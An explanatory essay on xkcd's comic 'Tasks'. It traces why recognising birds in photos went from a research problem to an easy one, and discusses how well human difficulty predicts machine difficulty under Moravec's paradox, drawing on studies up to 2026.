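# The xkcd comic "Tasks" and the difficulty of telling easy problems from research problems

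## What the comic says and what it means by "easy" and "virtually impossible"

"Tasks" is a single-panel comic about how long software takes to write. Randall Munroe published it on 24 September 2014 as number 1425 of xkcd, his webcomic about maths, language and science. Programmers still quote it to explain why two requests that sound alike can take vastly different amounts of work.

In xkcd's *Tasks* (2014), someone describes an app to a woman at a computer. When a user takes a photo, the app should check whether they are in a national park. She calls this an "easy GIS lookup" and asks for a few hours. A GIS, or geographic information system, is a database of mapped places and shapes, and the lookup would check whether the user's coordinates fall inside a park's boundary. The app should also check whether the photo is of a bird. For that she wants "a research team and five years". In the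 caption, Munroe writes that in computer science it can be hard to explain the difference between "the easy and the virtually ...".

Comics on xkcd also have a title text, which appears when the reader rests the pointer on the image. In this one, Munroe writes that in the 1960s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, gave "a couple of undergrads" a summer to make a computer identify objects through a camera. Munroe adds that people are still working on it half a century later.

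### The park

To check whether the user is in a park, the app first reads the phone's latitude and longitude. The phone works these out from satellites, mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi, and can store them in the photo file. The app then checks whether that point lies inside the park's boundary, which mapping databases store as a polygon, a list of corner points joined by straight edges.

Programmers have had a rule for checking whether a point is inside a polygon since at least 1962. They draw a ray from the point in any direction and count the edges it crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The rule works because the far end of the ray is outside the polygon, and each crossing switches between inside and outside.

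Suppose a rectangular park has corners at (0,0), (4,0), (4,3) and (0,3), and every ray is drawn to the right. A ray from a visitor at (1,1) crosses the park's boundary once, at (4,1), so the visitor is in the park. A ray from a visitor at (-1,1) crosses it twice, at (0,1) and (4,1), so that visitor is outside. A real park has a far more ragged outline, perhaps with a hole where somebody owns private land, but the counting works the same way.

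The ray from (-1,3) runs exactly along the top edge, so a program that counts every edge the ray touches gets three (left, top and right) and wrongly puts the visitor in the park. *When is a Point Inside a Polygon?*, a web page at the University of California, Davis, gives a fix learned from Alfred Schmitt in Karlsruhe. The program counts an edge only if one end is below the height of the ray, the other is at or above that height, and the crossing is to the right of the point. The left and right edges then count but the top one doesn't, which makes two and correctly puts the visitor outside. The fix also saves time, because on a boundary with 1,000 edges, typically only two to six have ends on different sides of the ray, and the computer can dismiss the rest by comparing heights. Rounding can still misplace a point that lies almost on the boundary, but a phone's position error matters much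 more there.

So the few hours go on finding a boundary file and connecting existing software to it. This assumes that the photo comes with coordinates. The photo-sharing site Flickr, whose engineers built a working version of the app within a month, called the park check "pretty straightforward" for a photo with GPS data in the file. The Next Web's *National park or bird?* (2014) made the same reservation about cameras that don't record a location. Without coordinates, someone would have to recognise the park from its trees and rocks, which most people couldn't do.

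The park check is also easier because governments have already defined national parks by drawing their boundaries on a map, so the programmer doesn't have to define what counts as one.

### The bird

"A photo of a bird" has no such official boundary. Researchers who build test sets for image recognition have to decide in writing whether to count a bronze eagle, a speck over the horizon or a cartoon duck. *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, a set of lecture slides by James Hays, reproduces the instructions that annotators followed in 2011 for PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in recognising twenty kinds of object in photographs. The entry for birds is just "All birds", but the general rules were more detailed. Annotators could skip an object if it was very small, or if so little of it was visible that they couldn't be sure what it was. Birds in mirrors and on photorealistic posters counted, but cartoon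 birds did not. The rules didn't mention statues, although toy cars counted if they looked just like real ones.

Even under these rules, marking the birds in a photo is slightly different from deciding whether it is a photo of a bird, which is what the client wants. The annotators marked every bird they could find, so they would mark a pigeon in the corner of a wedding photo, though few people would call that a photo of a bird. The client would have to decide whether such photos count.

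A client and a programmer could settle all of this in an afternoon, but the programmer would be hardly any closer to a program. "All birds" is a usable instruction for annotators because they can already recognise a bird. The computer starts with a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness at each point, and nobody knew how to write down which grids show birds. The numbers for the same gull are quite different depending on its pose, the lighting and whether a branch hides part of it. Different species can also have very different outlines, as penguins and hummingbirds do. explain xkcd's *Tasks*, a page where readers annotate the comic, adds that some things that aren't birds, such as a distant aeroplane, look a lot like one. Looking for a beak wouldn't solve the problem, because the programmer would then need a rule for recognising beaks.

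She would also run into trouble much lower down. A rule about shapes needs outlines, and outlines turned out to be hard to get. David Marr, a vision scientist who moved to MIT's AI laboratory in the 1970s, described the problem in the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982). As Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, tells it, edges that matter in three dimensions often don't show up as changes of brightness in the image at all. Texture produces a mass of false edges, and a real edge tends to fade out along its length and reappear in patches. He thought people had missed this because "we humans are ourselves so good at vision". (The wider claim, that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, goes by the name of Moravec's paradox.)

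### The summer of 1966

Munroe's title text refers to a real project, and its plan survives. Seymour Papert's memo *The Summer Vision Project*, dated 7 July 1966, set out how MIT's AI group would use its "summer workers" to build "a significant part of a visual system". The title text is right about the place and roughly right about the ambition, but less reliable on the details.

Papert wrote the memo, and Minsky's name doesn't appear in it. Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, coordinated the meetings. The memo divides the programming among eleven named people, many more than a couple. One of them, Leslie Lamport, later won the Turing Award. In a note on his report from the project, *Summer Vision Programs* (1966), Lamport recalls doing Lisp programming there but has no memory of the document.

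The programs would first divide a camera image into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the regions, and finally name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. For July, Papert wanted this to work on non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces, in front of a uniform background. In August the programs would move on to patterned objects, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and after that to tools and cups.

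Matthew Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a university mailing list, says the group did not expect to solve vision by September. He had heard Minsky tell the story to a class, and by that account the group was "not so naïve". It had set itself one specific early project and put Sussman in charge to bring in a fresh perspective. This account is second-hand, Minsky gave it long afterwards, and he had a reason to remember himself as sensible. But the memo supports him on the main point, since a program that names bricks and cups on a clean background is much less ambitious than one that identifies objects in any scene.

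The plan was still far too optimistic. It relied on the same kind of handwritten descriptions that the park check uses. A cylinder would be one smooth convex face next to another face with four sides, two of them straight and parallel. That description is reasonable, but an equivalent for a heron is hard to imagine. Even the simple shapes took years. Marr recounts that researchers narrowed the problem to matte white blocks on a black background and still found it difficult. By 1975 they had essentially solved the interpretation of line drawings of such blocks, but the solutions did not carry over to richer scenes as everyone had hoped.

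### Four things "hard" can mean

The word "hard" covers several different situations, and the caption makes sense in only one of them.

| What "hard" can mean | Example | What a programmer can say about the time |
|---|---|---|
| Much work by a known method | Tracing the boundary of every park in the world | Long, with a figure from similar jobs |
| No known method | The bird check, as the woman in the comic sees it | A guess |
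| Provably costly or impossible | Deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop | No amount of time is enough |
| Hard for people | Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers in one's head | Often very little |

The example in the third row is an undecidable problem, meaning mathematicians have proved that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Other problems are NP-hard, such as finding the shortest round trip through a long list of cities. Every known exact method for solving NP-hard problems can become hopelessly slow as the input grows. Most experts believe no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

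Munroe's programmer can't mean anything like that. Children recognise birds, so the task is possible, and it isn't hard for people. If anything, people would find the park check harder, as explain xkcd points out. The programmer asks for researchers, whereas for a big job of a familiar kind she would ask for more programmers. She sees the bird check as a research problem, a task for which nobody yet has a method known to work, so past projects give her no basis for her estimate of five years. One reader of the comic took the figure as a polite way of saying that the task might take forever. The client finds her answer so baffling because he can judge how hard a task is for him but can't tell whether a method exists.

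Computer scientists half-jokingly called problems that seemed out of reach in this way "AI-complete". *AI-complete*, an entry in the Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of programmers' slang, defines such a problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level artificial intelligence, and so is "just too hard". Its first example is "The Vision Problem", building a system that can see as well as a human. According to the entry, every attempt as of 2003 had failed because seeing appeared to need so much context and intelligence.

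The name "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", a term from the mathematics of computation. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, because mathematicians have proved that each can be converted into the rest. Nobody ever proved anything similar about vision, so calling it AI-complete expressed a belief about vision in general. Spotting a bird is a small part of vision, and it turned out to need much less than a human mind.

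### Easy with which parts?

One objection to the comic is that the park check isn't easy. In May 2020, a reader of explain xkcd who signed as Jules pointed out that it requires the GPS satellites, a military project that by Jules's figures cost 12 billion to set up and about 2 million a day to run, and that has to correct for both of Einstein's theories of relativity. It also requires maps, which took many volunteers or a government survey to make. Another reader, Lupo, replied that the woman has to write an app and may use what already exists. Jules partly agreed, saying that "previously solved" does equal "easy" for a practical developer, but not for a theorist.

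Lupo is right about the comic, because the client asks how long the work will take from now, and the satellites are already in orbit. But Jules has noticed that whether a task is "easy" depends on the parts available at the time, which is not apparent from the caption. The ray-crossing rule was in print four years before Papert wrote his memo. A programmer in the summer of 1966 could have coded it in an afternoon and still had no park app, since there was no GPS to supply the point and no ready database of boundaries to test it against. The park check was also hard in 1966, but in a different sense from the bird check, because people broadly knew what they would have to build, even though it was enormous.

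The bird check has since become easy too. On the comic's tenth anniversary, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today* that it had gone from "PhD-level to trivially easy", and listed several ready-made image models that a developer could use.

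## How Flickr answered, and what became of the bird problem

### What researchers could already do

By the time the comic appeared, researchers had made a big advance in recognising objects. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photos. A convolutional neural network is a layered model that learns from labelled images which visual patterns distinguish one category from another. Theirs, now called AlexNet, learned from 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories, including dozens of kinds of bird. Each program had five guesses per photo, and AlexNet missed the correct label on about 15% of the test photos, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

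It was unclear whether this would help with ordinary photos. Most ImageNet pictures have one object near the middle, while those in PASCAL VOC, the contest whose annotators had to mark "all birds", are more cluttered. Progress on PASCAL had been slow since 2010. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes a vigorous debate at the 2012 ImageNet workshop about whether AlexNet's success would carry over.

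To find out, they built a system that cut about 2,000 candidate regions out of each PASCAL photo, ran each region through a network like AlexNet, and scored it for each of the twenty kinds of object. The system was about twice as good at locating birds as the best earlier method. A popular older approach, which matched templates of an object's parts, had done worse on birds than on any of the other kinds of object except potted plants.

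The client in the comic only needs to know whether a photo contains a bird, not where it is. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) tested this easier task in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, as did Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) in *Return of the Devil in the Details*. All three studies measured average precision. The program ranks the test photos (or regions) from most to least bird-like, and the score is 100 if every bird comes ahead of everything else. On the yes/no task, a random order would score only a few points, because few of the photos contain birds.

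| Task | Study | Best score for birds without a convolutional network | Best score with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and outline each bird | Girshick and colleagues | 25.9 | 53.0 |
| Decide whether a photo contains a bird | Razavian and colleagues | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| Decide whether a photo contains a bird | Chatfield and colleagues | 67.5 | 92.5 |

Recognition of birds improved more than recognition of most other objects. Birds ranked fifteenth of the twenty kinds of object with the standard hand-designed method that Chatfield and colleagues used as their baseline, and fourth with their best neural network, behind trains, aeroplanes and people.

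The result from Razavian and colleagues in Stockholm matters most for the comic, because they didn't train a network. They downloaded OverFeat, which was already online, and ran each photo through it. They took 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers and fitted a simple classifier to them, a program that sorts inputs into categories, here "bird" or "not bird". Even the plainest version of this method scored 83.5 on birds. The paper came out in March 2014, so the method had been public for at least six months when the woman in the comic asked for a research team.

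Google had released similar technology to the public even earlier. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) explains that from May 2013 people could search their own unlabelled photos for thousands of things, such as flowers, jet skis and turtles.

In October 2014, a9t9's blog post *Kid, how have you grown?* reprinted the comic and remarked that xkcd didn't seem to know about large-scale deep neural networks. It reported that the best program in that year's ImageNet contest had an error rate of 6.7%, against 5.1% for a human, and called the bird check "a solved problem - including the species". The claim about species was too strong. Razavian and colleagues got 61.8% right on a test with 200 kinds of bird, even with a box already drawn around the bird. Birds in phone photos are often very small, and the post itself listed very small objects, along with unusual views, among the things programs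 still failed to recognize.

### How PARK or BIRD worked

Flickr released its answer, a web page called PARK or BIRD, on 20 October 2014, 26 days after the comic. Users uploaded a photo and got the result within a couple of seconds, according to Digital Trends' *Flickr's simple 'Park or Bird' tool is actually a demo*. The page checked for a park with the lookup that the comic describes, and for a bird with a convolutional neural network.

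Such a network receives the photo as a grid of numbers and passes small filters over it, each a square of weights. At every position, the network multiplies each weight by the number underneath it and adds up the results. Suppose a three-by-three filter has -1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is zero on an evenly grey patch, but 3 × (200 - 10) = 570 on a patch with a brightness of 10 down the left and 200 down the right. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges. The network then sets negative sums to zero. At some layers it also keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of the edge matter less.

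Each later layer processes the output of the layer below in a similar way. Flickr explained on its engineering blog that the first layer might respond to short lines, corners and small arcs, and the next to circles and other basic shapes. Further layers might respond to eyes and beaks, and layers above those to heads and wings.

The network learns these filters during training. A program compares the network's answer for a labelled photo with the label, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Flickr's network was trained on millions of images this way. Because the network learns to recognise both beaks and birds from examples, nobody has to write a rule for either.

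The progression from lines to beaks is slightly simplified, though. Girshick and colleagues checked which image regions most strongly activated individual units near the top of their network's filter layers. Some units responded to people or text, but others responded to arrays of dots or shiny reflections.

At the top, the network outputs a short list of numbers, called a vector, that summarizes the photo. Flickr didn't say how long the vector was. Research networks of this type typically used 4,096 numbers, but Chatfield and colleagues found that 128 worked almost as well, with their score for birds falling only from 89.5 to 89.2.

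Flickr then passed the vector to more than 1,000 classifiers, each trained to give a yes or no for one kind of object or scene. The simplest such classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Adding a category only takes a new list of weights, because all the classifiers share the same network.

One of the 1,000 was for birds. The same system also handled dogs, sunsets and cars, and the team hadn't set out to recognise birds in particular. Rob Hess, an engineer on the team, told The Next Web that Flickr already ran every uploaded photo through the system to improve the site's search.

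### Did Flickr refute the comic?

Flickr joked on its website that its bird recognition "took us less than 5 years to build", but said it was "definitely a hard problem" and still had room for improvement (PetaPixel, *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge*, 2014).

Flickr did not solve in 26 days the problem that the comic said would take five years. It built only a web page in that time, and said that it already had the technology and that its vision team had been working on recognition for about a year.

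That year's work also built on decades of research by other people. Girshick and colleagues trace convolutional networks back to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, a biologically inspired layered model from around 1980 that had no method for learning from labelled examples. Yann LeCun and colleagues showed how to train such networks at the end of the 1980s. Researchers used them heavily in the 1990s, then mostly dropped them for other methods until AlexNet, which depended on 1.2 million hand-labelled photos.

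For this reason, some readers think the comic was right and that others had already done the work. The wiki explain xkcd takes roughly this view, noting that many groups have put in the years of research. This is a fair account of the work bird recognition took, and five years for one team looks like an underestimate.

It only partly defends the comic, though. The woman is estimating what she still needs, and by September 2014 that was a free network and a few thousand labelled photos. OverFeat was already online, so if the GPS satellites don't count towards the park check, it shouldn't count towards the bird check either. Her estimate would have been reasonable in 2011 but was out of date by 2014.

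### From a demonstration to a dependable product

In its announcement, Flickr called the system "pretty good" at recognising birds but gave no error rate. A low error rate can be misleading when most photos don't show birds. The following made-up figures illustrate this.

Suppose 2% of uploaded photos show birds, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 1,000 photos, 20 show birds and 980 don't.

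| | Bird in photo | No bird in photo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "bird" | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Classifier answers "not bird" | 1 | 970 | 971 |

The classifier labels 989 of 1,000 photos correctly, but 10 of the 29 photos it flags as containing a bird don't have one, so about a third of its flags are wrong. This happens because photos without birds are so common that even 1% of them is half as many as all the bird photos.

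The same classifier would do far better at a birdwatching club. If half of the club's 1,000 photos showed birds, it would flag 475 correctly and 5 by mistake, so only about 1% of its flags would be wrong. For only one flag in twenty to be wrong on ordinary uploads, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. They could raise the threshold for answering "bird", but then the classifier would miss more real birds.

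Whether a third is too many depends on the use. Someone searching their holiday photos for birds can easily scroll past a few wrong results, but an app that reported every photo it flagged to a wildlife survey would be useless. Hess told The Next Web that Flickr's team was still learning how best to balance people's own annotations with the computer's.

### Bird recognition since 2014

By 2022 the bird check was a beginner's exercise. *Is it a bird?*, a notebook from that year's free online course by fast.ai, opens with the comic and then has students build a bird classifier. They download a few hundred photos from web searches for birds and for forests, then take a small network already trained on ImageNet and adjust its weights slightly to separate the two groups. The adjustment takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor, or less than ten seconds on a graphics card. According to the notebook,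 the result is generally 100% correct on photos held back for testing.

The exercise is easier than the comic's task, because the classifier only has to tell birds from forests. It has no category for cats, aeroplanes or weddings, so it labels each of them a bird or a forest. It could also classify many of the pictures correctly just by measuring how much of each one is trees.

Later tools don't need even that much training. Willison's *Is it a bird?* (2025) is a web page that checks photos or live video using OpenAI's CLIP model. Given a photo and a phrase such as "a bird", CLIP returns a score for how well they match, so a developer doesn't have to collect any bird photos. The model is a download of about 150 megabytes and runs in the browser, even on a phone, without sending the photo anywhere.

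Manufacturers have moved on to the harder problem of identifying a bird's species. In January 2024 the Austrian company Swarovski Optik presented the AX Visio binoculars. They identify about 9,000 species of birds and other animals at the press of a button, according to Domus' *Marc Newson designs world's first binoculars with bird recognition AI* (2024). TNW (2024) gave the starting price as €4,600. The binoculars also use GPS to narrow down the likely species, so they combine the comic's two tasks of locating the user and recognizing a bird.

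Bob Duchesne, who writes a birding column in Maine, thinks AI can recognise most species by sight and sound most of the time. But he argues that skilled birders also use location, habitat and behaviour, which he considers difficult to describe to an algorithm (Duchesne, 2025). He gives the example of a large raptor he saw about half a mile from a motorway. It held its wings flat, unlike a turkey vulture, and circled tightly, but not as tightly as a red-tailed hawk, so he concluded that it was a bald eagle. He didn't test any device on the bird, and GPS can supply location. The way a distant bird flies is a better example than location, because a single photo doesn't record it.

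Bio-VQA, a benchmark from November 2026, gives a more systematic picture. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to compare AI systems. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) put 1.86 million questions about 217,000 images to 18 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. All 18 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the largest had 38 billion parameters. Each got one attempt per question, without step-by-step reasoning. The results therefore don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

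In one set of questions, the models had to place an organism in the biological classification, from broad groups down to species. On average, they named the phylum correctly for 72.5% of images, the class for 54.5%, the genus for 24.7% and the full scientific name for 12.3%. The comic's question is near the broad end of this scale, since birds are a class. It is also much easier than the benchmark's version, because the models had to supply the name themselves, and the images included mosses and spiders as well as birds.

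The models often recognised names that they couldn't produce. They gave an organism's correct common name 3.9% of the time when asked for it outright, but chose it from four options 64.5% of the time. A specialist model, BioCLIP-2, gave the correct scientific name for 54.4% of images, twice as many as the best general model, but it had the advantage of training data that included the collection the images came from.

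The models did worse at skills that a person might not think of as separate. On photos of birds, 17 of the 18 did no better than chance at telling left from right, even when they had named the correct body part. They were also weak at counting animals. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the strongest models, counted groups of two to ten everyday objects correctly 94.9% of the time, but animals only 41.7% of the time.

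Rayeed and colleagues also showed the models pairs of photos and asked whether both were of the same individual animal. In the hardest version, the photos of different animals looked very alike and the photos of the same animal looked quite different. On this version, 17 of the 18 models scored below chance, which suggests that they relied on overall resemblance instead of the markings that identify an individual. A program built to identify individual animals made the same mistake when the researchers tested it on zebras.

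## Moravec's paradox: does ease for people predict difficulty for machines?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. A recent example seems to be vision-language models that can name a part of a bird but can't tell its left from its right.

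Moravec compared two groups of tasks at one point in time. Others have since turned his comparison into a general rule, which has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. The weak version is only that ease for people is a poor guide to ease for machines. If thousands of tasks were plotted by human and machine difficulty, the points would slope downward under the strong version and show little pattern under the weak one.

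The comic's point depends only on the weak reading, because the client's only mistake is to assume that a task he does without thinking will be easy to program. The comic doesn't illustrate the strong reading, because the park check is a lookup and doesn't take hard reasoning the way a game of checkers does. People find it harder than the bird check mainly because they haven't memorized the boundary of every park. Someone with the coordinates and a good map could do it in a minute.

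### Why seeing feels easy

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain has become extremely good at both. He called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which people haven't mastered yet. On this account, vision feels easy because everyone is an expert at it, while checkers feels hard because people are bad at it, so a computer doesn't have to be very good at checkers to match them.

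Marvin Minsky gave a different explanation in *The Society of Mind* (1986): "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People can write down the steps of long division because they go through them consciously, but they can't write down how they recognise a gull. This explanation fits what happened later, since computers became good at recognising birds once networks could learn from examples, even though vision is a skill that evolved long ago.

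In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) argues that a skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain why it is hard for machines. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that the skill must also have been valuable for survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it. Being good at communicating brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it.

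Erdil also works out what natural selection could have improved. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the strength of each one. Evolution could therefore shape only the brain's layout and its method of learning, and the equivalent of training a neural network happens within each person's lifetime. He estimates that this training takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by the age of 30. The leading AI systems already used more than that, and far more data. He reasons that if people are still better at some things, they must have better learning methods for them, and that those things should be the old and valuable skills.

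Erdil thinks these skills look easy because people vary so little in them. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so maths looks hard and walking doesn't. He therefore predicts that the wider the gap between the average person and the best after equal training, the sooner AI should automate the task. He calls this account speculative and treats the gap as "one signal among many". He also thinks human and machine difficulty are related, because brains and artificial networks work on similar principles.

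### Narayanan's objections

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he begins with the evidence, which he says nobody has ever collected. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. The difficulty is choosing the sample. He sorts tasks into four groups, with examples like these:

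| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, measuring how bright an image is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, identifying hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve problems like tic-tac-toe every day without attracting attention. Serious researchers give little attention to predicting stock prices because almost nobody makes progress on it. Playing football interests them because people prove that it can be done, and web search interests them because it is so useful. Anyone who looks only at football and web search will conclude that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa.

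Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, half of them easy for people and half hard. Of the 500 easy ones, 400 are also easy for AI, and of the 500 hard ones, 400 are also hard for AI. Ease for people then predicts ease for AI correctly 80% of the time. Now suppose researchers discuss every task on which people and AI differ, but only a tenth of the rest. They will discuss 140 tasks that are easy for people, and only 40 of those, or 29%, will be easy for AI, so ease for people will seem to predict difficulty for AI.

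This argument shows only that the strong reading could be an illusion. Narayanan doesn't estimate how many tasks fall into each group, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. The argument is less of a problem for the weak reading, because a client who wants an app doesn't know which group his request belongs to, and the exceptions are real even if they are rare.

Narayanan also thinks the evolutionary explanation overstates how well machines reason. Moravec was thinking of programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks in the 1970s. Such programs work when someone can state all the rules, as in chess, but soon fail in the real world, where reasoning takes common sense. Believers in the paradox usually list common sense among the things that are hard for AI, so they can't also hold that reasoning in general is easy for it. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be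 a separate skill, and may depend on abilities that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Moravec himself wrote that reasoning works only because much older, unconscious knowledge supports it, which is in tension with his view that reasoning isn't intrinsically difficult.

The last objection, from Narayanan, is that the paradox has made people too alarmed about superhuman reasoning and too relaxed about robots. People used to cite computer vision as a standard example of a hard problem, but stopped after the breakthrough of 2012.

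### Measuring both kinds of difficulty

Narayanan's statement that nobody has tested the paradox is now partly out of date. Several studies from 2026 measure how hard the same tasks are for people and for machines, although none samples from tasks in general.

In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave puzzles to 521 people and three AI models. Their main set had 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families, all simple enough for people and models to solve reliably. They measured difficulty for people by the time taken to reach a correct answer, and for models by the number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer.

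Within a family of puzzles, people and models largely agreed about which ones were harder. The average correlations were between 0.59 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, and the models agreed with one another no better than that. But when the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models turned negative, between -0.51 and -0.32.

Both results can hold because the families differ so much. Arithmetic puzzles, in which the solver has to make 24 out of four numbers, were the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. These made-up figures have the same pattern:

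| Puzzle | Time for people | Tokens for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maze | 20 seconds | 800 |
| Harder maze | 30 seconds | 1,200 |
| Easier arithmetic | 60 seconds | 200 |
| Harder arithmetic | 90 seconds | 300 |

People and the model both take longer on the harder maze than on the easier one, and longer on the harder arithmetic problem than on the easier one. But the two puzzles that take people longest take the model the fewest tokens. The order of difficulty is therefore the same for people and the model within each type of puzzle, but not between mazes and arithmetic.

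The pooled figure is the best evidence here for the strong reading, but it is fragile. Seconds and tokens are different measures, and the reversal comes largely from two families. A different set of five families might have given a positive result, so Narayanan's sampling problem applies here too.

A study of office work found the opposite of what the strong reading predicts. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim using emails, bank records and a company portal. The researchers called a task easy for people if a skilled user would need less than 30 minutes, and hard if they would need more than two hours. They called a task easy for AI agents, which operate the computer themselves, if the partial scores of five models averaged above 0.7, and hard if they averaged below 0.3.

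Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. So difficulty for people helps predict difficulty for machines, but ease for people is a much less useful predictor, since only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. One task included a pop-up that kept moving around the screen. A person can just close it, but an agent works from screenshots, and the button has moved by the time it clicks.

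The human-easy group is probably small, though. Its percentages correspond to one ninth and four ninths, so it could contain as few as nine tasks. The agents also did badly overall. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, and stronger models have come out since.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The tests that children found harder tended to be harder for the models too, and this pattern was stronger for the larger models. But there were only six tests, and within each one, the questions that were harder for children were only slightly more likely to be harder for the models. The clearest exception was mental rotation, which involves telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. All the models scored at about the level of guessing on this test.

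Perception is also the exception in *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about what other people think and perceive. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy was roughly close to how often two human experts agreed on the answer. But on some kinds, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models averaged only 30% to 80%, and the models did worst on questions about perception.

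The widest gap is in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which has 17 visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Tasks like these belong with football in the corner of Narayanan's table for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. They show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are compared with tasks in the other corners.

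Whether human difficulty predicts machine difficulty also depends on the model. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), people and small language models read deliberately confusing code. Models trained to reason step by step tended to fail on the same items as people, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while for the other models the correlation was close to zero. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools earlier results on marking pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed with each other on a question and how well models marked it.

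The strong reading therefore has little support beyond the pooled puzzles. The weak reading has more support, especially for tasks that depend on seeing, but it understates how well difficulty can be predicted among tasks of the same kind. For example, someone who knows that a model can solve small mazes can reasonably expect bigger ones to be harder for it.

### Maths before plumbing

Erdil's essay predicted an order of events that we can check two years later. He expected AI to automate the abstract parts of maths and science relatively early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and much of senior management. He expected it to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

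Maths has gone as he expected. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, a Google model worked in ordinary language within the time limit and scored 35, enough for a gold medal (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems, and Wang and colleagues consider the latest systems comparable to highly skilled human researchers. In software, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

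Household chores are a rough stand-in for plumbing, and robots are much less reliable at them. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Margondai and colleagues, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The robot maker Figure said its humanoids did better in September 2026, completing 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). But Figure published these results itself, and they cover only tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds.

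Tests with a simulated robot nearly matched the paradox. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), language models controlled a humanoid in ten kinds of task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and never failed at adding on an abacus or playing a tune on a toy piano. Yet no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. The results didn't divide neatly between mental and physical tasks, however, because Astra also succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart.

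Models can also respond well to a written description of a situation but misread the same situation when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they read the scenario as text. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of them brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would fail in ordinary use.

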